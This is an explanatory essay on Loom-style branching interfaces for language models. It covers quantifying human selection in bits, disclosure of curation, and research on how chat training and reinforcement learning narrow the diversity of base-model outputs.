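Loom's design depends only on one prompt having many continuations, so none of this counts against it. The analogy doesn't explain why a person should choose among them. Software can search a tree of chess moves and score the positions automatically because chess has a definite result, but a half-finished argument has no such score. Until software can supply a good substitute, somebody has to read the branches.

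### An academic tree built for inspection

*-generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zurich and the University of Konstanz, presents a tree interface with a different purpose, intended to help people understand and adjust a model's predictions. The tool is designed for linguists looking for biases or defects in a model, and for interested non-experts such as journalists and writers.

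The tree comes from beam search, a method that looks for text with a high overall probability. At each step, the program extends the paths it has kept and then keeps only the k most probable results. Suppose k is 2 in the ship example, and the program keeps "port" and "storm". If "port" continues with "of" at a probability of 0.5 and "at" at 0.3, those paths have probabilities of 0.333 and 0.200. Both are more probable than "storm and" at 0.123, so the program drops the "storm" branch after two tokens. A Loom user who preferred that branch would have chosen it. In generAItor, the branch remains visible, and the user can restart the search from there.

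The display shows information that Loom's tree leaves out. The width of a line shows how likely each step is, and its colour shows the mood of the text so far. Words with similar meanings have similar colours, so the colour changes when the subject does. Dotted lines mark repeated sequences. In one demonstration, GPT-2 gets stuck in a loop until the user chooses another branch. The user can also edit a node, ask for replacement words from a particular field, or train the model further on the text up to a chosen point.

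In Loom, a choice affects only the text that follows it, while in generAItor it can also change the model's behaviour in later sessions. Spinner and colleagues tested this adaptation separately and found that a few examples were enough to shift the model towards a user's preferences. They also used the tree in case studies of gender bias. They cite a qualitative user study as evidence that people can use the tool, but such a study does not establish whether writers or researchers produce better work with a tree. The tool came with GPT-2 and Bloom, an open-weight model, and Spinner and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-2 examples fall well short of the best models' writing.

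### Later versions and adoption

The public Python version of Loom remained experimental. According to its own description, the code is unstable and poorly documented, and users have to install it from the command line. It began as an interface to GPT-3 and later gained support for other companies' services and for models running on the user's own computer. Conjecture, where janus worked, hosted a version called Bonsai. People who looked for Bonsai after *Cyborgism* appeared found no public copy and learned that the newer versions of Loom were proprietary or private.

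Other developers made tree-structured generation easier to try. *Loom* by celeste (2023) is a plugin for Obsidian, a program for writing and linking notes. When the user places the cursor in a note and presses a key combination, the plugin generates a set number of continuations of the text before the cursor. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes a side panel that shows the tree and another pane that shows the full text of the current node and its siblings, so the user can compare branches without opening each one. Researchers can also branch from their existing notes without copying them into a separate program.

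The plugin provides the clearest figures on adoption. It was released on 3 May 2023 and had 6,302 downloads by February 2026, an average of about six a day. The busiest day, 4 September 2024, had 63 downloads. The plugin probably has far fewer regular users than downloads, because 59 versions have been released and someone who kept it up to date may have been counted many times. A link post on the forum LessWrong, *link to language models are multiverse generators*, calls Loom "now-well-established". That may be fair among people who experiment with base models, but they are a small group.

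Browser versions need no installation. One of them saves the tree in the browser every second, though its developer warns users to also download their work. It lets users write the settings for each model by hand, because companies that offer the same kind of text-completion service accept different settings. *textile* has simpler controls. It looks like a Game Boy, and the user moves through the tree with a directional pad and a few buttons. It connects to a service that offers many companies' models, including Llama, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude.

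Many of the models on such services are chat models, so the branches are more often several replies by the same assistant than different kinds of document. The interface still helps users compare the branches, but it cannot make the model's output more varied.

Some chat interfaces now let users branch conversations, so *textile*'s argument for a loom, that these interfaces treat conversations as disposable and do not allow branching, is no longer generally true. AI Dungeon later added a menu of past retries, according to its *Product Updates*. ChatGPT keeps alternative versions when a user regenerates a reply or edits an earlier message, and in September 2025 OpenAI added a command to continue from any point of a conversation in a new chat.

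Chat products commonly save alternative versions of a message, but they have adopted much less of Loom's other features. They usually branch between whole messages and show one version at a time. A user who likes the first half of a reply can ask for a revision, but normally can't cut the reply at that point, change its last word and have the model continue from there.

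## Choosing among outputs and measuring the human contribution

A tree interface makes it easy to generate alternatives, so most of the user's work is choosing between them. In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus calls the core of this work manual iterative rejection sampling. In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing samples from a distribution and keeping only those that pass a test. In janus's version, a person judges whether each continuation is good enough, and repeats this as the text grows. janus generates continuations until one is satisfactory, which takes fewer than five on average in some situations and more than a hundred in others. janus then continues from the chosen text and picks the next place to branch, usually within a paragraph.

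### Choosing paragraph by paragraph

Checking each paragraph before generating the next saves a lot of reading. Suppose that half of all generated paragraphs contain a mistake the user would reject, and that the user wants a text of 20 paragraphs without one. If the model wrote the whole text at once, only one in 2<sup>20</sup> texts, or about one in a million, would be free of mistakes. A user who checks each paragraph before going on reads two at each step on average, or 40 in all. The calculation assumes that the user notices every mistake and that a good paragraph doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next one.

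The same procedure can change where a text is going because, as janus points out, a user can select for any property that differs between continuations. If the model invents a different past for a character in each branch, choosing a branch settles the character's past from then on. janus types very little, often only half a sentence or a single word, partly because many of the texts are in styles janus finds hard to write in without spoiling them.

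Before building Loom, janus made a web app that ran many AI Dungeon games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations at once. The stories improved so much that janus at times almost believed the company had installed a more powerful model, but it had not. In one story, a character interrupted a fight to talk about a "Loom Space". janus made a new branch in which another character asked about it, and further down one of the branches the model produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time". janus had been steering towards a revelation of this kind but had not planned a manual. This is one user's recollection, and how remarkable the result is depends on how many other continuations janus passed over.

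### Counting bits of selection

Information theory offers a way to put a number on the user's part. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N options adds at most

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

janus has written an essay on quantifying curation and has published some stories with a count of this kind. Picking one of four paragraphs counts as 2 bits, picking the next from another four adds 2 more, and so on down the text.

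The formula gives a maximum because some choices are predictable. If three of four continuations are gibberish, almost anyone would pick the fourth, and the choice conveys little about what this particular user wanted.

Typed words need a different formula. If the model gave a word probability p at that point, a user who types it adds

$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}$$

The table applies both formulas, using the prompt "The ship sailed into the" and its three possible continuations at a temperature of 1.

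| What the user does | Bits added |
|---|---|
| Chooses one of 4 continuations | at most 2 |
| Chooses one of 8 continuations | at most 3 |
| Cuts a continuation at one of 100 places | at most 6.6 |
| Types "port" (probability 0.665) | 0.6 |
| Types "fog" (probability 0.090) | 3.5 |
| Types a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 |

Typing "port" adds little because the model would probably have written it anyway. The measure depends only on improbability, so a random string of letters would score far higher than a well-chosen word.

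Suppose a user makes a text of 2,000 tokens by choosing 20 times among eight continuations of 100 tokens each. If the model's uncertainty averages 3 bits per token, equivalent to a uniform choice among eight tokens, the text contains about 6,000 bits. Each of the user's choices contributes at most 3 bits, so all 20 account for at most 60 bits, or 1% of the total. The user could also have added 60 bits by typing one sentence of 15 tokens, if the model gave each token a probability of 1 in 16.

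Researchers can also use the measure to compare models. Gwern's estimates of how many poems it took to find one worth showing correspond to around 6 bits of selection for the largest GPT-2 and around 2 bits for GPT-3. Because the measure is logarithmic, misjudging the number of poems by a factor of two changes the result by only one bit.

### How a few bits can set the direction

Most of the 6,000 bits in the example specify details that the user doesn't care about, such as whether a sentence uses "large" or "big", or which city an anecdote takes place in. The subject, the thesis and the outcome of an argument take far fewer bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one entry in a list of a million, and 60 bits can distinguish about 10<sup>18</sup> possibilities.

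Early choices also affect the text that follows, so a user can determine much of it while specifying very little. In the ship example, a user who insists on "storm" adds 2 bits. The model then supplies the torn sails and the frightened crew without further help, because they are now likely continuations.

janus reports being able to control any feature of a story, but only a limited number at a time. If one continuation in a million contains the idea a researcher has in mind, finding it by selection would take about a million attempts and would add 20 bits of information. The researcher could add as much in a second by typing two words to which the model assigns very low probability. Selection is therefore better suited to ideas that the researcher would recognise but could not have written down beforehand.

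Some of the budget goes on rejecting faults. Gwern estimates how much in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, which applies the same kind of count to a picture. Gwern made it with the image generator Midjourney to accompany a quotation on a web page:

- The text prompt, of about 40 characters, contributed under 20 bits.
- Five to ten rounds of choosing the best of four images contributed under 20.
- A personal style profile, based on more than 9,000 ratings, contributed about 13.
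- A style reference found on Twitter contributed about 9.
- Erasing part of the image and choosing how to enlarge it contributed about 3.

The total is under 65 bits, compared with under 10 for the typical blog illustration, where someone types one to three words and takes the first result. Gwern thinks the better picture took roughly 100 times the effort for about six times the information. About 25 of the bits came from steps such as selection and repair, and many of the discarded images were malformed or missed the point. With a better generator, more of that effort would go into deciding what the picture should mean.

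The figure for the style profile is the least convincing. Gwern takes the logarithm of 9,000, which treats the profile as a single pick from 9,000 options, when it actually comes from 9,000 separate ratings. Even at one bit each, those ratings could carry up to 9,000 bits. Only a small part of that is likely to matter for any one picture, and nobody outside the company can easily tell how much. A writer who uses a model trained on their own notes would have the same trouble measuring what the notes contributed.

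### How far best-of-n selection shifts the output

A user who always generates n continuations and keeps the best is doing best-of-n sampling. The procedure produces a new distribution of texts, in which good continuations are more common than in the model's own. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. For best-of-n sampling it is

$$D = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}\ \text{nats}$$

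A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The derivation of the formula starts by ranking every continuation the model could write from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n samples has rank u with density nu<sup>n−1</sup>, which is concentrated near 1. The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, so averaging the logarithm of the density over the selected continuations gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

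For n = 8 the result is 2.079 − 0.875 = 1.204 nats, or 1.74 bits.

| n | log<sub>2</sub> n | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 |

Specifying which of eight continuations the user picked takes 3 bits. Much of that information is about where the best one happened to appear in the batch. If the user ran the prompt again, the best might be number two instead of number seven, with no effect on the kind of text that results. The divergence leaves out this information about position.

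Guaranteeing a continuation from the top eighth of everything the model could write would take the full 3 bits. Picking the best of eight samples doesn't guarantee this, because the chance that none of them falls in the top eighth is (7/8)<sup>8</sup>, or 34%.

janus's stopping rule avoids this. Someone who keeps generating until a continuation from the top eighth appears will also need eight on average, but the accepted text always meets the standard, and the divergence is exactly 3 bits. The price is that the amount of reading becomes unpredictable, which fits janus's range from under five continuations to over a hundred. In practice nobody can see where the top eighth begins, so a user's sense of what is good enough stands in for it.

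In the example with 20 choices among eight, the divergence totals at most 35 bits, compared with 60 for the simple count. The formula assumes that the user can rank all the continuations without ties. If several are identical or equally good, the true divergence is lower.

### When a wide spread is an advantage

A user who selects among outputs has a reason to prefer an unpredictable model. *Cyborgism* argues that making a model robust usually means improving its worst outputs, which a company needs if millions of people will read whatever its chatbot writes. A researcher who discards the bad outputs cares only about the best ones, and a model whose quality varies widely will produce more of them even if its average is poor.

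How much this matters depends on how many outputs the researcher reads. Suppose the quality of a model's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of n outputs then has an expected quality of

$$\mu + \sigma m_n$$

where m<sub>n</sub> is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.42 for n = 8 and 2.51 for n = 100. Take a chat model with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a base model with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who reads only one output should use the chat model. At eight outputs the two are almost exactly level, and at 100 the base model is well ahead, by 2.51 to 1.75.

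This assumes that the reader always recognises the best output. If the reader's ratings have a correlation of r with true quality, the gain from selection shrinks to

$$\mu + r\sigma m_n$$

The table compares a perfect judge with one whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality.

| Outputs read | Chat, perfect judge | Base, perfect judge | Chat, r = 0.5 | Base, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
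| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1.56 | 1.87 | 1.28 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 2.51 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

With the weaker judge, the chat model clearly leads at eight outputs, where the two had tied, and is still ahead at 100. The base model would catch up only at about 280 outputs. The base model loses more because nearly all of its quality came from selection, whereas the chat model's average output is good regardless of the judge.

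Using the same correlation for both models slightly favors the chat model. Its outputs differ less from one another, so a reader who makes errors of the same size with both models would rank the chat model's outputs less accurately. If r is 0.5 for the base model, it would be about 0.17 for the chat model. The chat model is still ahead at eight outputs, by 1.07 to 0.71, but the two are tied at about 50, and by 100 the base model leads by 1.25 to 1.13.

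The means and spreads here are invented, and real quality may not follow a normal distribution. If a base model's best outputs are rarer or more brilliant than the bell curve implies, the crossing point moves. But the calculation does show that the case for variance depends on the user reading many outputs and being able to tell which are good. A novelist choosing sentences largely sets the standard of quality, so r is close to 1. A researcher choosing between arguments about an unsolved problem may not find out for months which one was sound, and may meanwhile pick whichever sounds most like their own view.

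### Poems with and without human selection

*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2021) reports two experiments, with a total of 830 participants, on whether readers can tell a computer's poems from human ones. GPT-2, a base model, was given the opening lines of human poems and wrote continuations. The researchers paired each human poem with either the best of the resulting poems or one chosen at random. Participants had a financial incentive to identify the computer's poem correctly. They could identify it when it had been chosen at random, but not reliably when a person had picked the best one.

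GPT-2 wrote both sets of poems, so selection probably explains the difference. Participants also slightly preferred the human poems, whether or not they knew who wrote them, so a selected poem that could pass for human work was not necessarily liked as much as a human one.

Hitsuwari and colleagues (2023) found a benefit for quality as well, in *Does Human–AI Collaboration Lead to More Creative Art?* They asked 385 people to rate haiku by human poets and by an AI system. The AI haiku made with human involvement got the highest ratings for beauty, and those made without it did about as well as the human poets' work. Selection is easier with haiku than it would be with chapters or proofs, because haiku are short enough for a person to read many candidates and compare them as wholes.

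By 2024, AI-generated poems could fool readers without a human selecting the best ones. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in the style of ten well-known poets, including Chaucer, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, and used the first ones it produced. The 1,634 participants each judged whether ten poems were written by a human or by AI, and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 participants rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery think that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that people who did not read poetry regularly mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence.

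These studies differ in too many ways to show that selection stopped mattering between 2021 and 2024. ChatGPT 3.5 was much more capable than GPT-2 and, as a chat model, should produce a more reliable first attempt. Porter and Machery also did not test selected poems, so nobody knows whether picking the best of ten would have improved the ratings further. Their result does show that a reader's inability to spot a machine-written poem is weak evidence of human curation. It is also weak evidence of literary quality, because their readers preferred the simpler poems.

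### Disclosing how much selection took place

A reader who sees only the finished text can't tell whether it was the model's first attempt or was chosen from a thousand. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*. janus had used Loom to generate a chapter in the style of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan fiction. In the chapter, a professor describes magical books that hold many possible stories at once, in terms that seem to describe GPT-3 itself. Alexander calls this a "rigged demo" because janus had chosen a favourite after long use of Loom, and Alexander then quoted the best parts.

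A count of the choices in the Loom tree would miss the last step, which is choosing what to quote. Someone who quotes five paragraphs from a 20-paragraph story picks one of 15,504 possible sets, which can add as much as 13.9 bits. Each later editor, reviewer or enthusiast who passes on only the most striking lines adds more.

Counting the choices on the path to a finished text also leaves out the work on abandoned branches. Suppose a user makes the 2,000-token text with 20 choices, spends a week on 15 other versions, and then returns to the original. The path still has 20 choices and at most 60 bits. Choosing the original from the 16 complete versions adds at most 4 bits, which reflects little of the week's work. The path count is a reasonable measure of how much steering this particular text needed, but a poor guide to what another user could expect from an afternoon with the same model,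 because that depends on how often such searches fail.

janus gives a short disclosure in *language ex machina*, an essay by the base model code-davinci-002. The note names the model and gives the initial prompt, which was just the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code" and a quotation mark of the kind that starts an indented block. It adds that janus curated the text on Loom and made occasional small interventions and edits, and warns that some statements are untrue and that most of the links lead nowhere. janus hid this information behind a spoiler, advising readers who dislike confusion to open it first and everyone else to read it afterwards.

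This is more than many people publish with generated text, and it lets a reader rule out the idea that janus simply wrote the essay. But "occasional small interventions" could mean ten words or several hundred, and curation could mean choosing between two continuations or fifty. A fuller note would allow a reader to do the arithmetic. For the 2,000-token example, it would include:

- the model, its temperature and the complete prompt
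- the 20 choices among eight continuations of about 100 tokens, so that 16,000 generated tokens produced a text of 2,000
- any words the user typed, changed or cut
- the number of other prompts and complete versions the user tried
- whether the published text is the whole result or an excerpt

Saving the tree would provide most of this automatically, though not the attempts made in other files. Readers who don't want to work through a tree would learn more from a few continuations of the same prompt, shown without any selection, than from a total in bits, because they could compare those continuations with the finished text.

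## How chat training changes the range of a model's outputs

Choosing among continuations helps only if they differ. In 2022, users of OpenAI's newer models noticed that the continuations were often alike. In November of that year, janus described the change in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which compares GPT-3's base model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The term mode collapse came from work on image generators, and janus used it for strong biases towards particular continuations.

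### Mode collapse in text-davinci-002

janus gave both models the question "Are bugs real?" davinci continued it in many ways. text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer, even at a temperature of 1, and many tokens in the reply had a probability above 99%. If 20 tokens in a row each have a probability of 99%, the model will produce exactly the same 20 tokens 82% of the time.

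When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The bias towards 97 remained when the prompt attributed the number to a fair die. It largely disappeared when the prompt imitated a Python session, so text-davinci-002 could still produce an even spread in some kinds of document.

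Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they soon became incoherent. To see why, suppose the model gives the most likely token a probability of 99%, ten reasonable alternatives 0.9% between them, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens the remaining 0.1%.

| Tokens | T = 1 | T = 1.4 | T = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 99.0% | 81.5% | 17.5% |
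| Ten reasonable alternatives | 0.9% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| 50,000 nonsensical tokens | 0.1% | 13.0% | 78.1% |

A higher temperature moves probability away from the favourite, but most of it goes to nonsense because there are so many nonsensical tokens.

Editing the text often failed to change the outcome too. janus changed the reply about bugs partway through and let the model continue at a temperature of zero. Most of the new versions accommodated the change and then returned to the same conclusion, once word for word. janus called such endpoints attractors and found none like them in the base model. They are a serious obstacle for Loom users, who rely on small edits to take a text in a new direction. The essay also repeats an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Researchers there had trained a model too heavily to produce positive text, and whatever story they gave it, the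 continuation ended at a wedding party.

In the essay's original title, janus attributed mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on samples that people rated highly. janus added a correction and apologized for spreading the mistake. The observations still stood, but they now showed that mode collapse could occur without reinforcement learning.

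In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The model did not converge on 97, and the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than text-davinci-003's across several prompts. One reader objected that entropy at a single token can miss the problem, because wording can vary even when every story leads to a wedding. The same reader found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than those of text-davinci-002. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern mentions models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry, whereas GPT-3 had trouble rhyming.

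Later measurements support the objection. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from versions of the open model Olmo 3. After post-training for reasoning, the stories varied more in wording (a score that rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but less in meaning (a score that fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, also from March 2023, documented a related loss of calibration after RLHF. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. After RLHF, GPT-4 was less well calibrated and its probability was concentrated on fewer answers. Some concentration can be useful. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, a base model might answer "yes" in 80% of runs and "no" in the rest, whereas a good assistant would say "probably" every time. The assistant's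 answer is better for someone who reads only one, but its token probabilities no longer show how likely the claim is. This makes the sizes of the blocks in Loom's block multiverse view harder to interpret.

### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025) tested the loss of range more systematically in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with four chat models built from it. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three used the open Tulu recipe. Tulu-SFT had only supervised fine-tuning, Tulu-DPO was trained on pairs of better and worse replies, and Tulu-Full combined both methods with reinforcement learning.

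In the simplest test, each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The chat models strongly favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. Their chi-squared statistics, which measure distance from an even distribution, were roughly ten or more times the base model's. The base model also gave 7 more often than any other number, so chat training seems to have amplified an existing bias.

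When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the results looked more even. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four chat models came closer to equal frequencies than the base model, but they did so by avoiding repeats. A random sequence of ten numbers from 0 to 10 most often has three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The base model's sequences also had three repeats most often, while every chat model's sequences most often had none.

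They then had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see their probabilities. In each round, the program played the move that would beat the model's most likely choice. In hide and seek, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the place the model was most likely to pick. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. The top row shows the expected score for a player choosing evenly at random.

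| Player | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even random choice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

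The base models did best in all four columns, but they still did worse than random choice. The chat models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often are. The larger Llama-Instruct was almost completely predictable in some rounds. A chat model that can run code could call a random number generator instead, so the games are useful mainly as a clean measure of predictability, because the ideal distribution is known exactly.

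Poetry has no such ideal, so West and Potts used human judges. The 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full each wrote five four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. In 720 comparisons, people read pairs of poems on the same topic and judged which was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. West and Potts then identified the winning poem in each contest.

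| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine receptors and neurotransmitters, while a chat model's is about a rich aroma and a soothing friend. The judges' preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This suggests how training on such preferences could unintentionally reduce originality.

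The test is small, with only four topics. If the three models were equally original, a given model would still win all four contests about once in 81 attempts. Counting only the winners also favors the base model, whose poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, though the winner is what matters to someone who reads five poems to find one. The plain instructions probably put the base model at a disadvantage, because an experienced user would have written the opening of a poetry magazine instead.

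### Where in training the range narrows

Olmo 3's developers released a version of the model after each stage of post-training, so Karouzos and colleagues could see which stages narrow its outputs. All the versions start from the same base model, which has 7 billion parameters. The researchers generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows changes in variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

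| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Pairs of better and worse replies | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In this family, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of outputs the most, and reinforcement learning alone narrowed it little. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss in Think to its training data, which consisted of reasoning written by only two other models. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources, but it also started from the fine-tuned Think model, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the data. West and Potts had found that Tulu-SFT usually stayed closest to the base model. The two results are compatible if the breadth of the training examples matters more than the training method.

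Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. A base model that gives eight right answers and eight different wrong ones looks diverse, but removing the wrong ones is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among correct outputs alone. By this measure, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. A user who would have discarded the wrong programs anyway loses little to post-training, but one who wants different ways to write a correct answer loses much more.

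### Letting two models share a text

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat diversity and quality as separate scores that no single model maximises together. They first gave Llama-3-8B and its chat version a set of open-ended user requests and collected ten outputs for each. They measured diversity by grouping outputs with the same meaning and counting the groups. For quality, they took the average score from a reward model, a language model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

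| Model | Groups among ten outputs | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model was 3.15 times as diverse, and the chat model scored 5.95 times as high for quality. The diversity ratio is easy to interpret, although nonsense can form its own group. The quality ratio is harder to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Adding one point to every score would leave the ranking and the gap unchanged but cut the ratio to 3.8. A reward model may also score pleasant writing higher, as raters do.

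Their method, BACo, has both models read the same text and lets a simple rule decide which one supplies the next token. The most successful version works as follows:

1. If the chat model's most likely token is punctuation or formatting, the chat model supplies it.
2. Otherwise, the program looks at the highest probability in the base model's distribution.
3. If that probability is below a threshold, several continuations are plausible and the base model supplies the token.
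4. If it is above the threshold, the chat model does.

In the ship example, the base model's highest probability is 0.665, for "port". The base model would choose the next word if the threshold were 0.7, and the chat model would if it were 0.5. The user can trade quality for variety by adjusting the threshold. The program switches models only between words to avoid garbling them.

Wang and colleagues tried many thresholds and measured how much of the range between high diversity and high quality each method could cover. BACo scored 0.403 on average, and the best existing method, which also combines two models, scored 0.261. Four expert annotators compared BACo with the chat model at settings where the reward model scored them about equally. On one of the two sets of prompts, they rated BACo's quality at 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83 for the chat model, and judged BACo's outputs more creative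 79.6% of the time. On the other set, they rated quality at 3.83 for BACo and 3.44 for the chat model, and judged BACo's outputs more creative 61.8% of the time.

Having a base model in the pair mattered far more than using a careful rule to choose between the models. On the benchmark where Wang and colleagues compared rules, choosing at random scored 0.451 for coverage and the best rule scored 0.474, though random choice more often varied only the wording. When they paired two chat models under the same rule, coverage fell to 0.014.

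### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or concentrates it

For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning in which software checks the final answer and rewards correct ones. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

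$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a trained model solves problem A 90% of the time and never solves problem B, while its base model solves A 30% of the time and B 2% of the time. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 256 attempts at each, where one success is enough, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 99.7%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models from several families with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave reasonable probability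 to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training mostly makes models more efficient at finding reasoning paths the base models already had, while somewhat narrowing the range of problems they can solve. Their programming results are weaker evidence about base models, because those experiments started from models that already had chat training.

One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat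 its base model at every k up to 1,024.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read some of the solutions themselves. Of 25 very hard school-level problems that the base model answered, 24 had at least one sound solution. Wen and colleagues covered far more attempts, but used another language model as the judge, with some manual checks. That judge had learned from a reasoning model, so it may have judged reasoning in the trained model's style more leniently.

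*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives more direct evidence that training can add ability. Its experiments used artificial families of problems designed to need strategies the model did not have. After training in stages, a model solved one family completely. This shows that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model, but not that ordinary training on mathematics usually does.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked how much a base model could do with better sampling and no training. They replaced the probability p of each complete text with a value proportional to p<sup>4</sup>, which favours texts the model already considers likely. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has one possible ending with a total probability of 0.4, or with B, which has three possible endings with total probabilities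 of 0.2 each. For simplicity, we can square the probabilities rather than raise them to the fourth power. Squaring the probabilities of the first words gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so a low temperature favours B. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so this method favours A.

Nobody can list every possible text, so their program approximates the result. It generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and compares the two texts' probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. The procedure resembles a Loom session in which the model's probabilities replace the person's judgement. It generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

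Karan and Du's method raised the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 mathematics problems from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. On programming problems, the base model scored 57.3% with this method, higher than the trained version's 53.7%. But lowering the temperature alone raised the mathematics score to 69.0%, more than three quarters of the improvement. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, one of the three models that Karan and Du call base models, had already been through chat training.

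The method was much less effective on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried it on AIME problems with the base model Qwen3-4B. It solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems, while always taking the most likely token solved 16.7% and the trained model solved 23.1%. Favouring likely texts therefore cannot explain everything that reinforcement learning does.

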